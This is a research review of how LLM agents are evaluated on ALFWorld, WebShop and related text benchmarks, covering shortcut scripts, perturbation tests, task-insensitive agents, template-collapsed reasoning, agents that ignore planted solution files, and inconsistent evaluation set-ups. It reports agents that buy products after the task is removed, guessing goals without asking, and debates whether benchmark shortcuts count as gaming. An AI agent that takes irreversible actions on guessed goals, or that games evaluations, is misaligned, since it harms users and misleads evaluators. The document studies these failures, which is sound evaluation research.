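Researchers had found a related weakness in text games before they began training large language models on them. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) used 12 games from Jericho, a collection of text adventures written for human players, such as *Zork I*. The agent received a list of valid commands and learned by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each one from its text and the observation.

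They then used a hash function to replace every text with a fixed set of random numbers. The same text always produced the same numbers, but changing one word produced unrelated ones. The agent could recognise an observation it had met before but had no access to what the words meant, which would make the game nearly unplayable for a human.

The agent did slightly better with hashes than with words, averaging 25% of the maximum score compared with 21%. It did worse on only one game, *Zork I*, and almost doubled its score on another. When Yao and colleagues varied the games' random events from episode to episode, both agents averaged about 17%, so the similarity didn't depend on every episode unfolding the same way.

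They argued that the agent had memorised which commands had worked in which situations. It was trained and tested on the same game, and the list of valid commands left few enough choices to memorise. They also pointed out that such a list reveals information, because if "unlock box" is valid, there must be a locked box. They recommended testing agents on unseen games and making them write their own commands.

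ALFWorld already follows the first recommendation, yet Patrol solves every game in the unseen set. The hashed agent had memorised particular games, whereas Patrol relies on the simulator's tendency to put objects such as bowls in the same kinds of places, so new rooms are little obstacle to it. Shridhar and colleagues followed the second recommendation when they set up their own agent in 2020, before action lists became common in ALFWorld prompts.

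Another experiment from 2021 is closer to the list-reading version of Patrol. The agent saw the valid commands in ordinary words, but the only part of the observation it saw was the name of its current location. Its average score was 12%, compared with 21% for the original agent. Its best score at any point in training was nearly as high as the original's (35% compared with 38%), so it came across good sequences of commands but could not repeat them reliably. The list could not replace the description in those games, but it can in ALFWorld, because at most stops an agent only needs to learn whether the target is there.

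Later work also limits what we can conclude about language from the hashing result. In *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) used hashes to help an agent remember where it was and what it had last seen in each place. Adding these hashes to an agent that also read the text raised its average score on six games from 28% to 36%. An agent with only the hashes scored 21%, and even a perfect identifier for the state of the game gave only 22% without text.

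Gu and colleagues attribute the earlier agent's success to its separate hashes for the observation, the player's belongings and the location, which made two situations with the same belongings look partly alike. A single identifier for the whole state removes that similarity, so the agent has to learn every situation from scratch. They conclude that an agent needs little understanding of language to remember places, but does need it to cope with a very large number of situations and commands. By that account, ALFWorld is easy for Patrol partly because it has so few kinds of situation that a human could write down the right commands for all of them.

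### Whether a learned search order is gaming

A good reply to Chen and Chen's argument is that people look for bowls in cabinets because that is where bowls usually are, and nobody would accuse them of cheating. Shridhar and colleagues wanted agents to learn this. Their list of background knowledge that should help an agent in an unfamiliar house starts with the usual locations of objects, and also includes what objects are for and which actions have to come first. They also report as a success that their agent BUTLER learned to search all the kitchen drawers for a knife.

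By that standard, Patrol's frequency table contains knowledge the benchmark was designed to teach. An agent that learns a search order in some rooms and applies it in others has generalised in the way Shridhar and colleagues hoped. Calling this reward hacking, or even a shortcut, is misleading unless someone claims the score measures something else, such as how well the agent adapts its search to what it sees.

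The second part of the reply is that Patrol's developers wrote its command sequences, so the script did not have to learn that a bowl needs washing before it goes in the cabinet. Working out such steps can be hard for language models. Yang and colleagues tested Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option it is offered and writes no reasoning. With the action list and no training on the task, Jev solved 42 of the 134 unseen games. A typical mistake was to carry an unwashed knife straight to the drawer named in the task.

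The wording of the task greatly affected Jev's accuracy. ALFWorld phrases a cleaning task either as "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer", which gives the steps in order, or as "put a clean butterknife in drawer", which doesn't. Yang and colleagues asked Jev what had to happen next at points where the object still needed cleaning, heating or cooling. It was right every time with the first phrasing and 33% of the time with the second. A policy that chose at random from the list solved one of 134 games, so the list alone does not solve ALFWorld. An agent also needs a sensible order of steps, which Patrol was given but a model may have learned from experience.

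Using the action list is harder to defend by the designers' own standards, because Shridhar and colleagues abandoned it after their agents overfitted. They also saw no easy way to produce such a list in the three-dimensional simulator, which has no text engine to keep a record of the facts. Filling in command templates with every possible object gave thousands of candidate commands per step in some scenes. According to the instructions published with ALFWorld's code, the list is unavailable in the simulator.

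That argument is about household robots, but many agents work only in software, where the valid actions are often known. A shopping page has a fixed set of buttons, and an agent that chooses among them is using the page as intended. Yang and colleagues describe it as common practice to have code list the valid actions and a model choose one. Chen and Chen accept that an agent's use of the list may be "harmless in deployment".

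Whether the list is harmless depends on what produces it after deployment. For a robot, some other component would have to see the bowl before it could offer "take bowl 1" as an option, so the success rate would measure the agent and that component together. If that component sometimes offers objects that aren't there, the agent faces something like the decoy list. Developers can also use the list in training and remove it for the test. Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*, trained an agent that sometimes picked a random valid command during training but had to write its own commands when tested. It averaged 33% of the maximum score on ten Jericho games, more than the earlier agents they compared it with.

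Patrol sends only ordinary commands and does not tamper with the evaluation. The official expert is the only program in Chen and Chen's comparison that reads the game's internal facts.

A high score still supports several claims about an agent. The agent can complete these six types of task when it gets the same kind of input as in the test. If it also does well on the unseen games, its approach works in new rooms with similar arrangements. If it had to learn the order of steps for itself, the score shows that it did. This may be all a developer needs to know for a product with a dependable list of valid actions and tidy, predictable surroundings.

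Success on ALFWorld is not evidence that an agent gets its information from the observation, because the list was enough for Patrol. Nor is it evidence that the agent notices when an action fails. The unseen games do not show that the agent could search a place organised in an unfamiliar way. Chen and Chen say that Patrol's search order works because ALFWorld's rooms resemble one another, and that a benchmark with less regular layouts would need a weaker script for comparison.

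Their result also doesn't show that trained agents work like Patrol. A script that passes a test proves that the test can be passed that way, but an agent with the same score may still read every observation carefully. Finding out requires changing what the agent sees and checking whether its actions change.

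## What trained agents actually respond to

Chen and Chen made changes of this kind to the input of six open models, in a set of tests they call LOOKOUT. Two are Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had no training on ALFWorld. The other four are agents that other researchers trained from these models by reinforcement learning on ALFWorld and released. Three are small agents trained with PPO, GRPO and GiGPO respectively. GiGPO gives credit to individual steps as well as to whole episodes. The fourth agent, GiGPO-7B, is the strongest of the six models.

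Each agent received the kind of prompt it was trained on, with the admissible-action list and a history of only the last two observations and actions. LOOKOUT changes the observation and the list separately to find out which one an agent uses.

### Edits to single decisions

The first tests examine one decision at a time. Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from episodes that ALFWorld's hand-coded expert had solved, and edited each so the right next action changed.

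| Situation | Number | Edit | How the agent should react |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is not here | 400 | Add the target | Take it instead of moving on |
| The target is here | 247 | Remove the target | Stop trying to take it |
| The last action worked | 381 | Report "Nothing happens" | Deal with the failure before going on |
| The receptacle is closed | 348 | Show it as open and empty | Stop trying to open it |

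They measured the reaction with a quantity called responsiveness:

R = s × [π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input)]

Here A is the action the edit should affect, and π(A | input) is the probability that the agent chooses it. The sign s is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. For example, if an agent takes a bowl with probability 0.05 when the observation and list show no bowl, and 0.65 after an edit adds one, its responsiveness is 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.6. An agent that follows every edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores them scores 0. Chen and Chen estimated the probabilities from eight samples per prompt.

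They applied the edits to the observation alone, to the list alone, and to both. If an agent relies only on observations, editing the observation alone should have the same effect as editing both.

| Agent | Observation edited | List edited | Both edited | Failure report only, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| PPO-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
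| GRPO-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| GiGPO-7B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

No trained agent relies on one source alone. GiGPO-7B responds twice as strongly to the observation as to the list, while GiGPO-1.5B responds almost twice as strongly to the list as to the observation. The 7B model already favoured the observation by about two to one before training, and training roughly doubled both responses. The 1.5B model had little preference before training, and GiGPO increased its response to the list much more than its response to the observation. The gaps for PPO-1.5B and GRPO-1.5B are only 0.03 or 0.04, so these results don't establish that small models in general prefer the list.

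An edit to only one source also creates a contradiction, such as a cabinet that looks empty while the action list offers "take bowl 1". Agents never encounter such contradictions in ordinary games, and there is no obviously right way to resolve them. Consistent edits test more cleanly whether an agent reacts to its surroundings at all, and the GiGPO agents do fairly well on them.

As a control, Chen and Chen added irrelevant objects or reordered the objects. This altered GiGPO-7B's choices about as much as resampling from the same prompt did, so the agent was not simply reacting to any change in the text.

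### Whole episodes with less information

An agent may react to an observation without needing it to finish the task. To test this, Chen and Chen ran complete episodes under several conditions. In one, every observation was empty but the list was accurate. In another, the agent got normal observations and the decoy list, which offers to take the target at every receptacle. A third condition combined the two. They also tested silent failures, in which 30% of manipulations had no effect, and hints that named a true or false location for the target. The results for the 134 unseen games, in per cent, are:

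| Agent | Normal | Empty observations | Decoy list | Both | Silent failures | True hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO-1.5B | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 73.9 | 34.3 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 38.8 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
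| GiGPO-7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 64.9 |

GiGPO-7B solved 123 games normally, 100 without observations and 112 with the decoy list. With both changes it solved only 32, close to the 25 that the list-reading version of Patrol solved with the decoy list. Either the observations or the normal list is therefore enough for most of the agent's success.

Even in the combined condition, an agent could search by trying to take a bowl at each stop and checking the next list of commands. If the bowl isn't there, the agent's hands stay empty, and the list contains no command for putting a bowl down. The low scores suggest that none of the agents did this reliably.

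A bigger problem in interpreting these results is that the agents never saw altered episodes in training. GRPO-1.5B lost more than two thirds of its success when the observations were empty, although edits to the observation and the list had affected its single decisions about equally. It may have needed the missing information, or the unfamiliar blank in the prompt may have disrupted its decisions. Success under such a change is therefore better evidence than failure. GiGPO-7B's 74.6% success rate shows that it can solve most games without observations, but GRPO-1.5B could have fallen to 18.7% even if it doesn't normally depend on them. Chen and Chen suggest training a control agent on altered games, which would show whether agents fail because they need the observations or because they haven't practiced without them.

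The samples are also small. Each agent played each game once and always chose its most probable output. With 134 games, a score of 74.6% has a margin of error of about seven points. The drop from 123 games to 117 under silent failures could easily be chance. The larger differences are more reliable because GiGPO-7B shows the same pattern on the 140 seen games. It scored 97.1% normally, 78.6% without observations, 89.3% with the decoy list and 35.0% with both. However, one released agent per method and size is too few to attribute any of these behaviors to the method.

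### Failed actions and false hints

GiGPO-7B barely reacts when told that its last action failed. Its responsiveness was 0.03, even though the edited list also matched the failure. In episodes with silent failures, it immediately repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases.

The agent still solved 87.3% of the unseen games, far more than Patrol did under the same conditions. Chen and Chen found that the agent discovers a failure later, when the next manipulation is not available. For example, an agent that failed to pick up a bowl has no command for washing it at the sink. It then has to go back, and episodes last 7.4 steps longer on average.

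Training may explain why the agent rarely repeats an action. In the ordinary game, valid commands always work, so "Nothing happens" normally means that the command was wrong and repeating it would be useless. In the test with silent failures, valid commands can fail, so retrying them helps. A low repeat rate therefore shows that the agent has not learned to handle unreliable actions, but it may have learned a habit that makes sense when actions are reliable.

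When given a false hint, GiGPO-7B went first to the named receptacle in every unseen game, which is what most users would want. A wasted trip takes only a step or two, so it can't by itself explain why the agent lost 36 games. The agent must have searched badly afterwards, possibly because the false hint stays in the task description at every step, while the prompt includes only the last two steps of history. The agent could soon lose the record of having checked that place.

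### Acting without a task

The task is the only part of the prompt that LOOKOUT never removes. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and left the history, observation and available actions unchanged. It used 150 situations from ALFWorld, 100 from WebShop and 150 from ScienceWorld, a text environment for elementary science experiments. Each model's instructions were to analyse the situation and then either choose an action or ask the user a question.

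Five models gave ten responses to each situation. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the model took an ordinary action instead of asking about the task or giving no usable answer.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
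| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

In one WebShop case, the previous action had selected grey on a page for curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the prompt did not state the user's goal, but it inferred from the click that grey must have been a requirement and bought the curtains. In 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash explicitly acknowledged that the requirements were missing, but this was evidently not enough to make it ask for them.

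Liu and colleagues then separated situations by how strongly they suggested a next step. In a cued situation, the visible history supports a particular action. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe will probably open the safe. In an unresolved situation, the agent still has to choose an object, destination, product option or procedure. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses to cued situations and 28.9% of responses to unresolved ones. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar, at 93.7% and 14.3%, but Qwen3-8B usually acted in both kinds of situation, at 99.5% and 95.4%.

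The overall ALFWorld figure therefore depends heavily on which situations were sampled. Of the 150 situations, 104 were cued, 35 were unresolved, and 11 were too unclear to classify. A sample with more unresolved situations would have made GPT-5.6-Sol look much more careful. The contrast was smaller in WebShop, where GPT-5.6-Sol acted in every response when all the visible options had been chosen and in 89.2% of responses when one was still open.

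Continuing without a task can be reasonable. The history came from an agent that knew the task, so the objects it had picked up and the options it had selected are clues to the goal. Opening a safe is also easy to undo. The WebShop results are more worrying than the ALFWorld ones because a purchase is not easy to undo, and a page with every option selected does not show the user's price limit or other requirements.

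In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, the models played whole episodes with incomplete or contradictory tasks and could ask for the missing information. They asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 episodes. In ALFWorld, not asking often did little harm, because a model can guess "put a kettle in the shelf" from "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate was 90.0% with such tasks and 94.7% with the full ones.

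In ScienceWorld, by contrast, the damaged task could omit the rule for which box an object belonged in, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. In 62 pairs of episodes, it succeeded with the full task but failed with the damaged one, and in 59 of those pairs it asked no questions.

### Old actions under a new task

Liu and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce recorded responses from successful episodes. If a recorded agent is holding a book beside a shelf, its next action is probably to put the book on the shelf. A model can predict this from the situation alone and achieve the same low training loss as if it had checked whether the task mentions the shelf or the desk.

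To test this, they kept the situation the same and changed the task so that the recorded action became wrong. They built 458 such cases and sampled five responses to each. The table shows how often (%) five of the seven models they trained still chose the old action before and after 800 training updates.

| Model | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after | WebShop, before | WebShop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
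| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 14.3 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 18.9 | 6.3 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 42.9 | 0.1 | 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 | 55.0 | 4.9 | 22.9 |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. This may have nothing to do with the task, because an untrained model may rarely produce the expert's action under any instructions. The results after just 20 updates partly address this possibility. Ministral-8B chose the old ALFWorld action in 14.0% of responses at that point, so most of its increase came later. Comparing these rates with how often each model chooses the recorded action under its original task would be a better test.

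Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on responses that began by restating the task, but this did not solve the problem. In one ALFWorld test, the trained model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer. A mistake like this doesn't always ruin an episode, since the agent can pick the phone up again.

They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text affects how the model processes another part. They averaged the weights from the response to each word of the task across the whole network, using the same 500 prompts and responses throughout. This average fell during fine-tuning, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention to the task fell in most of the network's attention components in 20 of the 21 combinations.

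Attention weights are weak evidence of what a model uses. Early layers of the network can copy information about the task into the representations of later words, so the model can use it without attending to the task directly. Averaging the weights also hides any single component that carries the decisive information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, which is why they ran the test with replaced tasks. That test deserves more weight because it measures actions.

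### A training loss that makes the task matter

Liu and colleagues propose an addition to the training loss called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL). Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable a model finds a recorded response, so ordinary fine-tuning tries to make it small. TPNLL compares its value under two tasks:

ρ = loss under a replacement task ÷ loss under the original task

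A high ratio means that the response fits its own task much better than the other one. For each example, the method records the ratio at the start of training (ρ₀) and adds a penalty if the current ratio (ρ) falls below it:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

Suppose a response starts with a loss of 1.0 under its own task and 1.5 under the replacement, a ratio of 1.5. Training reduces these losses to 0.20 and 0.22. The model now predicts the response almost as well under the replacement task as under its own, and the ratio has fallen to 1.1. The penalty is 0.3 × (log 1.5 − log 1.1), or about 0.09. To avoid it, the model has to keep the response less likely under the replacement task.

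The replacement comes from the ten training tasks with the most similar wording. Random replacements gave results close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because a recorded response is already implausible under an unrelated task, so there is little left to learn.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained agents on kinds of task left out of training. These were cooling tasks and two-object tasks in ALFWorld, and tasks from 30% of the product categories in WebShop. The success rates below are percentages averaged over three training runs.

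| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 54.9 | 25.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, TPNLL | 59.4 | 32.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, ordinary | 57.9 | 32.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, TPNLL | 65.1 | 37.0 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 26.4 | 30.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TPNLL | 29.9 | 33.2 | 57.2 |

Some individual gains are about the same size as the variation between runs. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained 4.5 points on ALFWorld, while the standard deviation of its ordinary runs was 4.4. The gains are more convincing taken together, because all nine comparisons showed one.

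A version for reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's success on the held-out tasks from 46.7% to 59.4% in ALFWorld and from 70.4% to 74.5% in WebShop. It only partly prevented the model from choosing old actions. In WebShop, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of old actions from 10.0% to 34.8%, and the modified version still raised it to 28.4%. A model can therefore succeed more often on new tasks while still often ignoring a changed requirement.

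### Examples in the prompt

Language-model agents depended on familiar patterns before researchers trained them on these environments. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a prompt format in which a model alternates between written thoughts and actions. Each ALFWorld prompt contained two worked examples. The best trial solved 71% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 45% for prompts that contained only actions. The format also succeeded on 40.0% of WebShop tasks.

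Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) pointed out in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that both examples in the prompt always came from the same type of task as the test. When they used examples of another type, the success rate collapsed.

| Model | Both examples of the same type (%) | Both of another type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 1.6 |
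| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 6.6 |

Some of this loss could come from missing vocabulary, because an example of a simple task doesn't show the command for washing an object. But missing vocabulary can't explain why a heating example, which contains all the steps of a simple pick-and-place task, reduced GPT-3.5-Instruct's success on such tasks from 18% to 0%. The model apparently copied the example's pattern instead of taking the steps the task required.

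The evidence on written thoughts is more mixed. Verma and colleagues replaced the thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase with no information about the task. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, but Claude 3 Opus's fell from 56.6% to 30.0%. These two models played only 60 games each. Useful thoughts may have mattered to Claude 3 Opus but not to GPT-4.

These results are from models of early 2024. GPT-5.6-Sol scored far higher than any of them, reaching 94.7% on ALFWorld in Liu and colleagues' set-up, which provides a list of admissible actions. The study still matters for interpreting older ReAct scores, because the prompt already contained two solved examples of the same kind of task.

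### Reasoning that fits any input

Trained agents usually write some reasoning before each action, and this text can also lose its connection with the input. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. Researchers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, to check that training is going well. An agent can produce varied text for each situation while drawing on the same stock phrases everywhere, and entropy would not reveal it. The distinction follows from a standard identity:

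H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is its variety for a single input. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how well the input can be identified from the reasoning. In template collapse, the mutual information falls while the variety for each input stays high.

Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information with a matching test. They calculate how likely the model would be to write a given piece of reasoning in response to each prompt in a batch. If the reasoning is specific to its own prompt, that prompt should give it the highest probability. If the reasoning would fit any of 64 prompts equally well, the test identifies the right one only about one time in 64.

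In their experiments, the mutual-information measure fell before the agents' success did. Across runs with different training settings, it had a modest correlation with success (0.39), while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. There were exceptions, such as in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where one way of selecting training data raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the measure dropped from 0.83 to 0.20.

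Their explanation is that reinforcement learning needs attempts at the same task to earn different rewards. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns little from comparing them. The training loss usually also includes terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour and its output varied. These terms continue to act on all reasoning in the same way, whatever the input, and gradually reduce the differences between the model's reasoning on different inputs. When Wang and colleagues trained mainly on tasks with large differences in reward, Sokoban success rose from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four environments rose by 6.9 points.

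If this explanation is right, the risk should grow as agents approach perfect scores on ALFWorld. An agent that solves a game 95% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding in all eight attempts, which leaves no difference in reward between them. Wang and colleagues did not test ALFWorld. They list WebShop among their environments, but their main results cover only Sokoban, two kinds of mathematics problem and a navigation game.

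Specific reasoning also doesn't guarantee a suitable action. The model that restated the task about two cellphones and then used the drawer would do well on the matching test, because its text identified the task exactly. LOOKOUT and the replaced tasks test this more directly because they measure what the agent does.

### Answers that agents find and leave alone

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three other benchmarks to test whether agents use helpful information they did not expect. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps, they added a command to the help page with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The open model gpt-oss-120b displayed the page in 97.5% of attempts but used the command in 0.5%. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the same model came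 across a solution file in 81.2% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37.1%.

Agents that leave such a file alone seem to do so through inattention. Suspecting a trap or wanting to avoid cheating could be a good reason to ignore the file in a test, but the agents' reasoning rarely showed either motive. Engländer and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning that followed each discovery, and it found no case of suspicion and a stated preference for solving the task independently in at most 4.9% of cases. Usually the reasoning did not mention the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. Written reasoning can omit a motive, but the agents' reactions to small changes in the prompt also point to inattention. Asking agents to reflect right after the discovery raised use of the Terminal-Bench file to 53.3%, and directly instructing them to run it raised use to 95.0%.

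With low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 11.1% of attempts, less than a third of the rate with high effort. Narrow training also seemed to make models less likely to use the planted command. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld used it less often than one fine-tuned on a wider range of terminal tasks (3.7% against 6.3%), though it solved more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%).

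Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of fine-tuning to make agents respond to unexpected information. In one, files disappeared and returned during an episode, and in another, the agent had to recover from misleading steps. None of them made agents use planted solutions more often. An agent trained on altered ALFWorld games, the control that Chen and Chen propose, might therefore learn to handle those alterations and still miss others.

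## How set-up choices change the reported scores

An agent's score can change several-fold with the set-up alone. In the table by Du and colleagues, the open model Qwen2.5-7B solves 7.8% of WebShop tasks with a plain prompt and 19.5% with a ReAct prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the same model solved about 37% of WebShop tasks at the start of training. It was allowed 50 steps per episode but took just over seven on average at that point, so the higher limit probably explains only part of the gap. The prompt, the catalogue and the choice of instructions could all have contributed.

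### The size of the store

WebShop's catalogue has 1.18 million products, but many evaluations use a much smaller store. In *TSBPO*, Yu, Mu and Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on all 500 test instructions in a store of 1,000 products, where it succeeded in 81.1% of episodes. In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the general model GPT-4.1-mini on 100 instructions in the full store, where it succeeded on 30%. The full store needs roughly 40 GB of memory and takes several minutes to start, which is a practical reason to use the small one.

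A small store is easier because it contains fewer near misses, meaning products that meet most of a request but not all of it. If the full catalogue had 2,000 pairs of black women's flats, a random sample of 1,000 products would contain one or two of them. An agent in the full store would have to find the pair with the right strap and width among many similar ones, while an agent in the small store might find only one pair that comes close. Searching is also easier in the small store, because the 50 results that WebShop returns for a query cover 5% of its products but only 0.004% of the full store's.

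An agent trained in a small store can also learn individual products. Yu and colleagues collected up to 224 attempts per training update, some of them continuations of earlier attempts, and tested the agent after 100 updates. By then it had made at most about 22 attempts for every product in the store, so few products will be new to it in the test, even if the instructions are.

The small store is harder in one respect, because it has fewer substitutes for the intended product. In the full store, the choice oracle bought a substitute on more than a third of requests. The small store is probably still easier overall, but measuring the effect of store size would require running the same agent in both stores with everything else unchanged. The 81% and 30% above don't measure this effect, because the models, their training and the instructions also differed.

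The number of products shown per page and the way prices are handled can also change the task. An agent that sees three products per page has less to read and compare than one that sees ten, but it may need more steps to reach a product further down. Some products have a price range instead of a single price. In one episode from Zhu and colleagues, the agent bought clogs listed at $21.98 to $23.98. The user's limit was $100, so the range didn't affect the reward. If the limit had been $23, the reward would have depended on which price the program used, and a set-up that fixed the price could score the same purchase differently from one that drew it at random.

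### Step limits and test instructions

Published step limits for WebShop include 15, 30 and 50. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows 15 steps, and *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) allows 30.

The same step limit can allow different numbers of actions, depending on what counts as a step. Huo and colleagues count an agent's reasoning and action as one step, since the agent writes both in one response, while Zhu and colleagues count a written thought as a separate step. One of the agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was looking for yellow pillow covers and opened the "Features" tab, where the "Buy" button doesn't work. It tried to buy from there three times and ran out of steps. Six of its 15 steps were thoughts. In a late round of the experiment, 27% of the failed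 WebShop episodes ended at the step limit.

The limit matters less for agents trained to buy quickly. In the experiment by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, the average episode shortened to about four actions as the success rate rose above 85%. That is close to the minimum of three actions for a purchase, and it left most of the 50 steps unused.

The number of test instructions also varies. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to imitate a larger one and tests it on 128 instructions. The table lists WebShop results with their set-ups. A dash means that the paper's main description of the experiment doesn't give that setting.

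| Paper | Agent | Products | Instructions | Step limit | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xiong and colleagues, June 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | – | – | 50 | over 85 |
| Zhu and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini | 1.18 million | 100 | 15, including thoughts | 30.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini with notes from earlier attempts | 1.18 million | 100 | 15, including thoughts | 42.0 |
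| Xu and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | – | – | 15 | 77.5 |
| Huo and colleagues, August 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | – | – | 30 | 78.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3-4B, trained | – | 128 | – | 33.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 1,000 | 500 | 15 | 81.1 |

The 82.6% that Du and colleagues reported in November 2026 is among the highest results here. Huo and colleagues describe WebShop as having 1.1 million products, but don't specify how many their agents could search.

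The model alone doesn't easily explain the low score from Chen and colleagues. They also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, a common method, and it reached 31.3%. Huo and colleagues list 71.4% for GRPO with a model less than half that size. Training length or the set-up must account for much of the difference, but we can't separate the two using the published descriptions.

### A baseline that did not reproduce

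WebShop's simple rule baseline buys the first search result. One user who ran it with the released code got a task score of 26.3 and a success rate of 3.6%, far below the published 45.8 and 19%, and asked WebShop's creators why. This baseline should be the easiest to reproduce because it involves no training.

Those published figures come from the trial on Amazon, so they were the wrong ones to compare with. In the simulated store, the rule scored 45.6 and succeeded on 9.6% of instructions. That success rate is about half the one published for Amazon, but a large gap remains.

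In the user's breakdown of the reward, the option score was zero, as it should be for a rule that never chooses options, and the attribute score was 41, compared with 66.6 in the original study. The price score was suspiciously low, at 6.3%. A full reward requires an acceptable price, so the 3.6% of purchases that succeeded must be among that 6.3%. That would mean more than half of the affordable purchases earned the full reward, even though the rule can't select a size or colour. A problem with the price data, or with how the user averaged the price scores, seems more likely.

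The user did not state the catalogue size, so this case doesn't show whether a small store helps or hurts the rule.

### Which ALFWorld games and which commands

The first thing to check about an ALFWorld score is whether the agent played the seen or the unseen games. Yu and colleagues note that the published scores they compare their agent with come from the seen games. Their agent solved 97.8% of seen games and 96.6% of unseen ones, averaged over ten attempts at each game. Chen and colleagues' best student model solved 57.9% of seen games and 55.2% of unseen ones. Both gaps are small, as we might expect when the new rooms resemble the old ones.

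Scores for single task types are less stable. On pick-and-place tasks, the agent that Yu and colleagues trained scored 97.4% on seen games and 87.9% on unseen ones. There are only 24 unseen games of this type, so always failing three of them would be enough to produce the lower score.

Access to the admissible-action list can matter much more. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B almost never succeeded in the experiment by Che and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues use a set-up between providing the full list and providing none. Their agent calls functions such as "go_to" and "take" and fills in the object itself, so it has the right verbs but can still issue an impossible command. In one episode, the agent repeatedly tried to go to a book it had not yet found, and in another it spent its last 20 steps trying to go to a cabinet where it was already standing. An accurate action list would not have included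 either command.

### Prompts, demonstrations and partial rewards

Zhu and colleagues also show how much the prompt format matters. They gave GPT-4.1-mini worked examples in four formats.

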